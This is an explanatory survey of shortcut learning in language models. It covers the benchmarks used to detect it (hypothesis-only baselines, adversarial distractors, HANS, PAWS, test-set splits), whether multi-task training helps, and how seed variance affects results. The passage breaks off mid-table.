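# Shortcut learning in language models, and whether multi-task training reduces it

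## What are shortcuts and multi-task training?

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model picks up a rule that works on most of its training examples but is not the task its designers meant it to learn. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether language models could tell if one sentence follows from another, using pairs like "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" and "The banker stopped the actor". The second sentence does not follow from the first, because the judge stopped the banker. But every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so a model that only compares words will answer "entailment", the label for a sentence that does follow. The same rule gives the right answer for "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor". If a dataset consisted mostly of pairs like that, a model could get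 most of them right by comparing words, and training would do little to teach it a better rule.

Multi-task training means training one model on several tasks at once, with most of its parameters shared between them. Researchers first used it mainly to raise accuracy, especially on tasks with little labelled data. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) later proposed it as a remedy for shortcuts.

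### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by how well they generalise. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting (memorisation is the extreme case). A shortcut also does well on those new examples and fails only when the data change systematically. The intended solution still works after such a change.

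Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Position was a spurious feature, which correlates with the label only in the training data, while shape was the core feature, which determines the label in every setting. In the example of the judge and the banker, the spurious feature is the overlap in words and the core feature is who did what to whom.

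A spurious feature can still be useful evidence. Sentences that share all their words often entail one another, so word overlap is a reasonable basis for guessing without other evidence, though it does not prove entailment. Which features count as core also depends on what people want from the task, as Geirhos and colleagues concede.

In the stars-and-moons data, shape and position agreed on every training picture, so there was no way to tell from the data which one mattered. Real datasets usually contain some counterexamples, which are training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In MNLI, a large training set described below, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Tu and colleagues, who call counterexamples "minority examples", counted 727 pairs in which all the words of the second sentence occur in the first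 but entailment is the wrong answer. The two counts of counterexamples presumably differ because the matching criteria do. Both are less than 0.2% of the dataset.

A model can make mistakes without relying on a shortcut, and accuracy on an ordinary test set may not distinguish the two cases. Suppose the word-overlap rule is right on 90% of such a test set. A model that follows the rule scores 90%, and so does a model that understands the sentences but makes random errors on one pair in ten. On a test made only of counterexamples to the rule, the first model scores zero and the second still scores about 90%. Memorisation is easier to detect because accuracy drops even on new examples from the same source as the training data.

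Social bias and shortcut learning overlap but are not the same. Geirhos and colleagues cite an Amazon hiring tool that learned from past human decisions to prefer men. Even without applicants' names, it inferred gender from the names of women's colleges. They link some, but not all, unfairness problems to shortcuts. The word-overlap rule is a shortcut that disadvantages no particular social group. Conversely, if the labels in every available dataset contain the same prejudice, a model can reproduce it and still pass any accuracy test that uses those labels.

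Shortcuts have many names in the literature, including "dataset bias", "annotation artifacts" and "spurious correlations". *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists other kinds besides word overlap, such as answering "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "no" or "never", or looking for the answer to a question at a fixed position in a passage.

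### Three tasks and their training sets

Most research on shortcuts in language models concerns three tasks, each with one or two commonly used training sets.

In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 550,152 training pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave these examples, in the same order: "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The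 pets are sitting on a couch".

Photo captions cover a narrow range of English, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) collected MultiNLI, or MNLI, in much the same way from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government documents. They describe it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 392,702 training pairs, all from five of the genres. The labels in both corpora are good but open to dispute. Where five people labelled the same pair, all five agreed about 58% of the time.

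Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which the question-and-answer website Quora released to help find duplicate questions. Joshua New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* quotes a duplicate pair in which one question is "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and the other is a longer version with the words in a different order. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine English language tasks, reports that QQP has about 364,000 training pairs and that 63% of QQP pairs are not duplicates. The easy shortcut is to call two questions paraphrases when they contain the same words in any order.

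In extractive question answering, a model answers a question about a passage by selecting a stretch of that passage. The standard dataset, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), contains 107,785 questions and answers based on 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity"; the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". Crowdworkers wrote the questions while looking at the passage. The interface disabled copying and pasting and displayed a reminder to use their own words, which should make plain word matching less useful but cannot rule it out.

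### Pre-training, fine-tuning and testing

The models in the central experiments learn in two stages. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pre-trained Google's BERT, the standard example, on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, with no human labels. They selected 15% of the word pieces in each text, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. The model also learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. RoBERTa, which also comes up often, has the same architecture but was pre-trained on roughly ten times as much text.

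Fine-tuning then adapts the pre-trained model to a labelled dataset. It adds a small output layer, or head, and adjusts all the parameters, including the pre-trained ones. For NLI, the body of the network (the encoder) turns the premise and hypothesis into vectors, and the head multiplies one summary vector by a matrix with one row per label to get a score for each label. For SQuAD, the head scores every word as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer. Heads are much smaller than encoders. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters and a summary vector of 768 numbers, so the matrix for three NLI labels adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. Almost everything the model learns about comparing sentences must therefore be in the encoder.

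Researchers usually test a trained model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. This is called in-distribution testing, and it assumes that P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the label. A model that relies on a shortcut passes such a test, because the spurious feature predicts the label as well in the test data as it did in training. In out-of-distribution testing, the two distributions differ.

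To expose a shortcut, an out-of-distribution test has to break the link between the spurious feature and the label. A change of genre may not do this. MNLI has a "mismatched" test section drawn from five genres missing from its training set. ESIM, a pre-BERT neural network that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI, scored 72.3% on familiar genres and 72.1% on unfamiliar ones. The similar scores may not show robustness, because crowdworkers wrote both sections under similar instructions. McCoy and colleagues suspect that this way of collecting data makes counterexamples scarce in any genre. If they are right, a word-overlap rule would carry over from travel guides to letters. Challenge sets break the link on purpose. The two that matter most here are HANS for NLI, the source of the judge and banker example, and PAWS for paraphrase.

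### How multi-task training works

In the usual design, all the tasks share one encoder and each has its own head. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, built such a model, MT-DNN, on top of BERT and trained it on the GLUE tasks. Their procedure cuts each dataset into small batches, mixes the batches from all the tasks and shuffles them. When a batch of question pairs from QQP comes up, the encoder processes it, the QQP head makes predictions, and the training algorithm adjusts that head and the encoder to reduce the error. The MNLI head stays as it was. So anything the model learns from QQP can affect its answers on MNLI only through the encoder. (Instruction tuning, the later practice of fine-tuning a language model on many tasks phrased as written instructions, does without separate heads.)

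Work on shortcuts normally has one target task, on which performance is judged, and one or more auxiliary tasks that are there to help. The quantity that training tries to make small is then

L = L_target + Σ a_k L_k

where L_target is the average error, or loss, on the target task, L_k is the average loss on auxiliary task k, and a_k is the weight of that task. With every a_k at zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. Chen, Zhang and Yang (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning in Natural Language Processing*, describe many ways of choosing the weights, from setting them all equal to adjusting them during training.

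Sampling a dataset more often has much the same effect as giving it a larger weight. A common scheme picks a dataset of size n with probability proportional to n^α. At α = 1 large datasets dominate, and at α = 0 all datasets are equally likely to be picked. Tu and colleagues set every weight to 1 and call this equivalent to sampling in proportion to size. But if each dataset's loss is averaged over its examples, the two are equivalent only when the datasets are the same size, and theirs ranged from 30,000 to 549,000 examples. They report that changing the weights made no significant difference, so this discrepancy probably matters little for their results.

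There are two main reasons to hope that multi-task training weakens shortcuts. Liu and colleagues argue that training on several tasks together keeps the encoder from fitting the peculiarities of any single one. Tu and colleagues point to earlier work in which multi-task training reduced the number of examples each task needs, which could help when there are only hundreds of counterexamples. However, the formula for L does not penalise shortcuts. MNLI and QQP both reward attention to shared words, so an encoder that represents word overlap very well could lower the loss on both.

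The early successes of multi-task training came from in-distribution tests, so they don't show whether it reduces shortcut learning. With the same architecture, multi-task training raised accuracy from 72.0% to 83.4% on RTE, an NLI dataset with 2,500 training examples, but by only half a percentage point on MNLI, which has 393,000 examples.

Training on tasks in sequence is closely related to multi-task training. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) fine-tuned a pre-trained model on a large labelled task such as MNLI, then on the target task. This raised the larger BERT model's score on RTE from 70.0% to 83.4%, the same as MT-DNN's. Joint training applies the auxiliary loss throughout, but the last stage of sequential training uses only the target loss, so nothing stops the encoder from losing what it learned earlier. *When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate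 Fine-Tuning* (Weller, Seppi and Gardner, 2022) compared the two approaches on GLUE. For a pair of tasks, joint training did better when the target dataset was the smaller of the two, and sequential training did better when it was the larger. This rule held in more than 92% of the cases where it applied, but it concerns accuracy on GLUE and may not hold for reliance on shortcuts.

Data augmentation, which adds examples to the target dataset, is a more direct approach. Someone who knows that a model relies on word overlap can write sentence pairs like the one about the judge and the banker, label them correctly and add them to the training set, where they go through the same head as the other examples. This works, but it requires knowing the shortcut in advance and having a way to produce counterexamples. Multi-task training requires neither, which is much of its appeal. The two methods are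 sometimes very similar. When Tu and colleagues train on MNLI with SNLI as an auxiliary dataset, the task and labels are the same, and only the separate head distinguishes this from adding half a million examples to the target dataset.

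## What shows that language models rely on shortcuts?

Researchers mostly infer shortcuts from a model's behaviour. The four common methods are hiding part of the input, adding a distracting sentence to it, building a new test set, and splitting an existing one. Each is designed so that a model using the shortcut would score differently from a model doing the task. The experiments on multi-task training mostly use purpose-built test sets, but the other methods help to show what those test sets miss.

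### Hiding the premise

In natural language inference (NLI), the label describes a relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A classifier that gets only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than always choosing the most common label, unless the wording of the hypotheses is correlated with the labels.

Models can often predict the labels in natural language inference (NLI) datasets from the hypothesis alone, without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words, on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on unfamiliar ones, against a baseline of about 35%.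 Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural sentence encoder and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. Their model beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried. On SPR, a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model given both sentences was 80.6%.

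In SNLI and MNLI, the cues come from the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", replaces details about the people with a count. The neutral one adds a purpose (she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family), and the contradiction adds the word "not". Workers used these strategies repeatedly. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged some of them, since their sample answers about dogs contain generic nouns, scenery and purpose clauses, each typical of the same label throughout the corpus.

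Poliak and colleagues measure how strongly a word w points to a label l by the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In their SNLI list, "Nobody" scores 1.00 for contradiction and "sleeping" scores 0.88. Most of the captions describe people doing something, so saying that the people are sleeping is an easy way to contradict the caption. Hypothesis length is also a cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

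The hypothesis-only classifier's score shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether models trained on both sentences use it. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, acknowledge this, citing a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger which found that NLI models still use the premise in practice even where they could do well without it. Not every cue is an artifact either. In SPR, a model can guess without reading any premise that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as knowledge about the world, which differs from knowing that crowdworkers tend to write "sleeping".

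A dataset with a low hypothesis-only score can still contain shortcuts. The test cannot detect the word-overlap rule, for example, because that rule needs both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others. Comparing a full model with a hypothesis-only one can also mislead when the test is very hard. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset for which people wrote hypotheses intended to fool a model. RoBERTa, trained on that dataset, scored about 43% on its two hardest parts with both sentences and about 42% with the hypothesis alone. It is more likely that the test items were too difficult for the full model than that it ignored the premise, because the same model scored about 86% on MNLI, far above its hypothesis-only counterpart.

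In the one direct comparison available, replacing crowdworkers with language models made labels easier to predict without the premise. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions. BERT, fine-tuned on the hypotheses alone, scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written datasets and 72% on a matching portion of SNLI. Bad labels do not explain the difference, because when the researchers checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

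The language models repeated themselves far more than people did. "Swimming" occurs about 16,000 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, and 92% of the time the label is contradiction. If the three labels are equally common, roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions involve swimming. The cues also overlap with the human ones, since a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself. The study used a single prompt, models from 2023 and no filtering of the output. The crowdworkers were also advised not to reuse sentences, and a model that handles each caption separately cannot follow that advice. So the figures may overstate the problem for carefully produced data, but they are a good reason to run a hypothesis-only test on any NLI dataset written by a language model.

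### Adding a distracting sentence

For question answering, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested trained models directly by adding one sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it, so the correct answer stayed the same. A model that looks for the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question should wrongly take its answer from the added sentence.

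Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
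3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers throw out any sentence that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

This leaves up to five versions of the sentence. AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A weaker variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random.

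Jia and Liang ran the test on 16 published models, all older than BERT, and measured F1, which gives partial credit when a predicted answer shares some words with the correct one. The models' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to about 47 under AddOneSent, so most of the drop does not depend on choosing the worst of several attempts. The score of people who answered the same questions fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent and to 89.2 under AddOneSent. Their score fell further under AddSent mostly because someone given up to five tries is likely to slip on one of them.

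The wrong answers largely rule out the explanation that scores fell because longer or odder passages confuse the models in some general way. When one of the four main models went from right to wrong, it chose its new answer from the inserted sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The pattern of successes also fits word matching. One model, the BiDAF ensemble, tended to resist the distractor when the original passage repeated part of the question exactly. A run of four words from the question appeared in the passage in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. When the passage contained such a run, the real answer presumably had a close word match to compete with the fake one.

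Another of their procedures, AddAny, searches for ten English words, in any order, that lower the model's score as far as possible. It reduced the average score of four models to 6.7. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut that matters in practice, because the added text is gibberish and the search requires thousands of queries to the model for some questions.

The distractor test shows that a model chooses a superficial match over the correct answer when a passage contains both. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary passages, which may rarely include a second sentence that closely resembles the question. A good score is also hard to interpret once a model has trained on similar distractors. Jia and Liang retrained one model with AddSent-style sentences in its training passages, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractor to the start of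 the passage and changed the list of fake answers (for example, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage"), the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original's 34.3. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject a few familiar names.

### HANS

Challenge sets apply the same idea to a whole test set. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues, targets three rules that a model might use in place of NLI. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words, and under the constituent heuristic, any complete phrase or clause within it. Each rule is a special case of the one before, but the test items do not overlap, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is an unbroken run of words from its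 premise.

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, which gives the right answer in five of them and the wrong answer in the other five. A program filled each template with words to make 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in total. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant grammatical patterns. Otherwise a model might fail simply because it had never seen "believe" followed by a clause. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

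BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. Its accuracy on HANS was as follows.

| Heuristic | Example where the heuristic fails | Accuracy when entailment is correct | Accuracy when it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
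| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

Three older networks, also trained on MNLI, did about as badly or worse, with accuracies between 1% and 11% when entailment was not the correct answer.

These numbers are persuasive because they are so far below 50%. BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, as the heuristics predict, whereas sentences that were merely difficult should have produced something closer to guessing. Crowdworkers did not find HANS easy either, scoring 76%, but they did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%). Those figures leave out more than half of the original participants, whom the researchers excluded for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%.

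BERT's accuracy varied between templates. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators"). But it scored 39% on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", and about 50% on clauses after words like "if" and "unless". A model that applied only the overlap rule would score zero on all of these, so BERT seems to rely heavily on overlap but make exceptions for some constructions.

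In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, so a model that always answers "entailment" would get the same scores as one that does so only when the words overlap. BERT's accuracy on MNLI is evidence that it doesn't always answer "entailment", since it gets 84% right and a model that did would get about a third. It is also hard to tell from HANS which of the three heuristics a model follows, because a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will fail all three parts.

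A model that fails HANS may still be capable of the task. When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, none of them test pairs, it scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. So BERT could represent the relevant distinctions, but training on MNLI alone had not led it to use them. However, a high score after training on the added pairs may reflect little more than knowledge of the 30 templates. HANS scores also vary a good deal between training runs, so a result from a single run deserves some caution.

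### PAWS

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is roughly the equivalent of HANS for paraphrase identification, but it uses real sentences instead of templates. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it to address a gap in QQP. Only about 1,000 of QQP's question pairs consist of exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. That leaves around 200 non-paraphrase pairs from which a model could learn that word order matters.

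Most of the non-paraphrases come from swapping words within a sentence. A program first labels each word or phrase with its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. It treats the sequence of labels as a template and fills the slots from left to right, using only words from the same sentence with the right label, while a language model scores how natural the result sounds. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" turns into "Can a good person become bad?" The program keeps the best new sentence if the language model rates it nearly as natural as the original. About 3% of the candidate sentences passed this stage.

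Swapping usually changes the meaning, so swapping alone would produce too few paraphrases. To get paraphrases with a different word order, Zhang and colleagues used back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back. They used a translation system to produce its five best German versions of each sentence, then translated each version into English in five ways. They kept sentences with nearly the same words as the original and favoured those with a different word order. One such pair is "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia".

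Annotators corrected or rejected bad sentences from the swapping program, and five raters judged whether each pair from either method was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of the five agreed. Of the swapped pairs, 67% of those from Quora and 88% of those from Wikipedia were not paraphrases, compared with about 5% of the back-translated pairs. The researchers also created more pairs by matching a swapped sentence with a back-translation of the original, and labeled them based on the earlier judgments. The complete dataset has 108,463 pairs.

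PAWS-QQP is the part that matters most for work on shortcuts. It consists of 12,665 pairs made from Quora questions, and it contains only swapped pairs because the translation system handled Quora questions badly. Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP, from a simple word-counting model to BERT. All six scored at least 83% on QQP's own test set, but between 29.0% and 38.9% on the 677 PAWS-QQP test pairs. BERT fell from 90.5% to 33.5%. About 31% of PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so BERT's score there is close to what a model would get by labeling every pair a paraphrase.

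As with HANS, suitable training data helped BERT a lot. When Zhang and colleagues added the roughly 12,000 PAWS-QQP training pairs to QQP, BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose to 85.0%, and its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. The word-counting model only improved from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS-QQP. This suggests that the two models failed the challenge set for different reasons. The word-counting model could not have done much better because it has almost no information about word order, while BERT was capable of doing better but had not learned to from QQP alone.

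PAWS has more natural sentences than HANS, and human checks make its labels trustworthy, but it gives less detail about which kinds of sentences a model gets wrong. HANS has a separate score for each grammatical construction, whereas PAWS-QQP mixes different kinds of swaps together. Neither measures how much a shortcut contributes to a model's score on ordinary data, since a model could fail on nearly every pair of a rare kind and lose almost nothing on the standard test.

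### Splitting an ordinary test set

A fourth approach is to sort unmodified test items by whether a known shortcut would solve them. If a model does much better on the items that the shortcut solves, it may be using the shortcut.

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split test items into "easy" ones, which it labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it did not. They then tested three models that had trained on both sentences. The best of the three, a pre-BERT network called DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On the familiar genres of MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. That is a reasonable reading, but the hard scores are also about twice what guessing would produce, so the models must have learned a fair amount besides those cues. Some of the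 difference between the easy and hard scores may also be due to the items themselves. A hypothesis that a simple classifier labels correctly could be easier for any model, for instance because it uses common words in a typical way.

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, turned the approach into a more careful measure for question answering. For each suspected shortcut they wrote a small program that assigns a number to every question in SQuAD's validation set. For the shortcut of picking an answer close to words from the question, the number is the distance in words between the correct answer and the nearest question word. A threshold on that number divides the questions into two groups, A and B. The researchers then measured how often the model's answer matched a reference answer exactly, on 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group. This gives a range of accuracies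 for each group, and their measure, which they call prediction bias, is the gap between the two ranges:

bias = max(0, low_A − high_B, low_B − high_A)

Here "low" and "high" are the points that cut off the bottom and top 2.5% of the sampled accuracies. Suppose a model's accuracy ranges from 82% to 88% on group A and from 70% to 76% on group B. The averages differ by about 12 points, but the measured bias is 82 − 76 = 6 points. If the ranges overlap, the measured bias is zero.

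This makes the measure conservative, and Mikula and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. However, they also tried many thresholds and kept the one that gave the largest gap for BERT, which could exaggerate a difference that arose partly by chance. For answer distance, this threshold was seven words, which put 1,651 of the 10,570 questions in the group where BERT did worse.

They applied the measure to seven features:

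- the distance between the answer and the nearest question word
- the number of words that the question and the passage share
- the position of the sentence that contains the answer
- the similarity in wording between the question and the answer
- the length of the answer
- the number of names in the passage of the type that the question calls for (such as people, for a question beginning with "Who")
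- whether the answer comes before or after the subject of the question

Models biased on purpose give an idea of what a strong shortcut looks like on this kind of split. These networks were trained from scratch only on the questions in the easier group for a given feature. Depending on the feature, they got 18% to 59% of the easier group right, and 4% to 19% of the harder group.

Models may score worse on one group of questions because those questions are harder, not because the models rely on a shortcut. Mikula and colleagues checked this by comparing the models with people. Several people had answered each question in SQuAD's validation set, so the researchers could score their answers against one another and calculate a human bias in the same way. Only answer length produced a considerable gap for people, probably because it is less clear where a long answer should begin and end. Most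 models had a similar gap on answer length, so this gap is little evidence of a shortcut. Difficulty is a less plausible explanation for the gaps on the other six features, at least to the extent that people and models find the same questions hard.

Mikula and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa model on three other question-answering datasets and tested it on the same SQuAD groups. Every bias found in the SQuAD-trained model also appeared in a model trained on at least one of the other datasets. After training on one of them, TriviaQA, all the biases were larger. Because models can learn the same biases from different datasets, testing a model on a dataset it was not trained on may not reveal its shortcuts.

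Splitting uses realistic questions and shows better than a challenge set how a shortcut affects ordinary performance. But it is observational. Unlike Jia and Liang, the researchers do not alter the feature while keeping everything else fixed, so a gap could be due to some other property that goes along with it. The gap can also shrink because a model gets worse on the easier group without improving on the harder one, so Mikula and colleagues report accuracy on the harder group next to the bias. Several shortcuts can also apply to the same question, since an answer near the start of a passage may also be near words from the question. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) deals with this by sorting examples according to three shortcuts (answer position, word matching and answer type) and selecting those where only one works. This makes it easier to tell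 the three apart, although an unidentified shortcut could still explain the result.

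## How far can the tests be trusted?

A model can score higher on HANS or PAWS without relying less on a shortcut. The gain can come from a different random seed, a general tendency to answer "non-entailment", or training settings that researchers chose by looking at similar test data.

### Variation between training runs

In fine-tuning, the new output layer starts with random weights, and the program shuffles the training examples. A number called the random seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and changed only the seed. Every run started from the same pre-trained model, so only the weights in the small output layer differed at the start.

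On MNLI the runs were almost interchangeable. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS they all did well when entailment was the correct answer, but not when it was wrong:

| HANS pairs where entailment is wrong | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 points |
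| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 points |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 points |

Across the 100 runs, accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. The main conclusion of the original HANS study still holds, since no run did much better than guessing on any of the three heuristics. But the 16% accuracy it reported for lexical overlap is a standard deviation below the mean of the 100 runs.

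Comparisons between training methods are more fragile. Suppose that researchers train one model in the ordary way and one with an auxiliary task, and that the auxiliary task has no effect at all. The difference between their two lexical overlap scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two models will differ by more than 10 points over half the time. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed for each method:

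n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a true gain of 10 points, n is about 23.

Accuracy on the whole of HANS varies less between runs. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten BERT runs. But this is mostly because the lexical overlap pairs in the table are only a sixth of the dataset and accuracy on the rest hardly varies. A real 10-point gain on the lexical overlap pairs would raise the overall score by less than 2 points.

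Other models have the same problem as BERT. Diender (2023), in *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, fine-tuned RoBERTa 30 times and found that it did better than BERT on HANS but still varied a lot on the same lexical overlap pairs. On small datasets, even in-distribution scores are unstable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a standard deviation over five seeds of about 4.3 points on RTE, compared with 0.3 on the much larger QQP. Large models also vary between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, differences between seeds in a 35-billion-parameter model exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

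Repeating only the fine-tuning may also understate the variation. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would differ more if each run had its own pre-training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this with 278 small models pre-trained on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their seeds and ended with nearly the same pre-training loss. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities, using examples from within the Americas or within the rest of the world. On test examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. The fine-tuning seed generally mattered much less than the pre-training seed. The task is artificial and does not measure shortcuts directly, but the results are a reason to doubt that a finding from one pre-trained checkpoint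 will hold for another.

### Separate regions of the loss surface

If the seed merely added noise, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models might be slightly different versions of one solution. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found instead that they fall into distinct groups. They took the five best and five worst of these models on the lexical overlap pairs where entailment is wrong, and blended the weights of two models at a time:

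θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from model B to model A. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary MNLI data along this line. The loss stayed low between two good models and between two bad ones, but rose in the middle between a good model and a bad one. The two kinds of model thus lie in separate regions of low loss. Models trained on QQP also formed groups, and a model's group predicted its accuracy on PAWS-QQP.

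Longer training may not move a model out of the wrong valley. When Juneja and colleagues followed QQP models through fine-tuning, some near the boundary between the two groups drifted towards the group that did better on PAWS-QQP, but those well inside either group moved further in.

The "good" MNLI models may still have relied on shortcuts. Those that did well on HANS's lexical overlap pairs tended to do worse on its constituent pairs, so they seem to have replaced a rule about shared words with one about shared phrases. If only the lexical overlap score were reported, this would look like a clear improvement.

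### When a model just changes its answers

A model that follows the overlap heuristic answers "entailment" to almost everything in HANS. Anything that makes it say "non-entailment" more often will raise its score on half of the dataset, even if it understands the sentences no better than before. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Model | Accuracy when entailment is correct | Accuracy when it is not | Overall |
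|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 10% | 55% |
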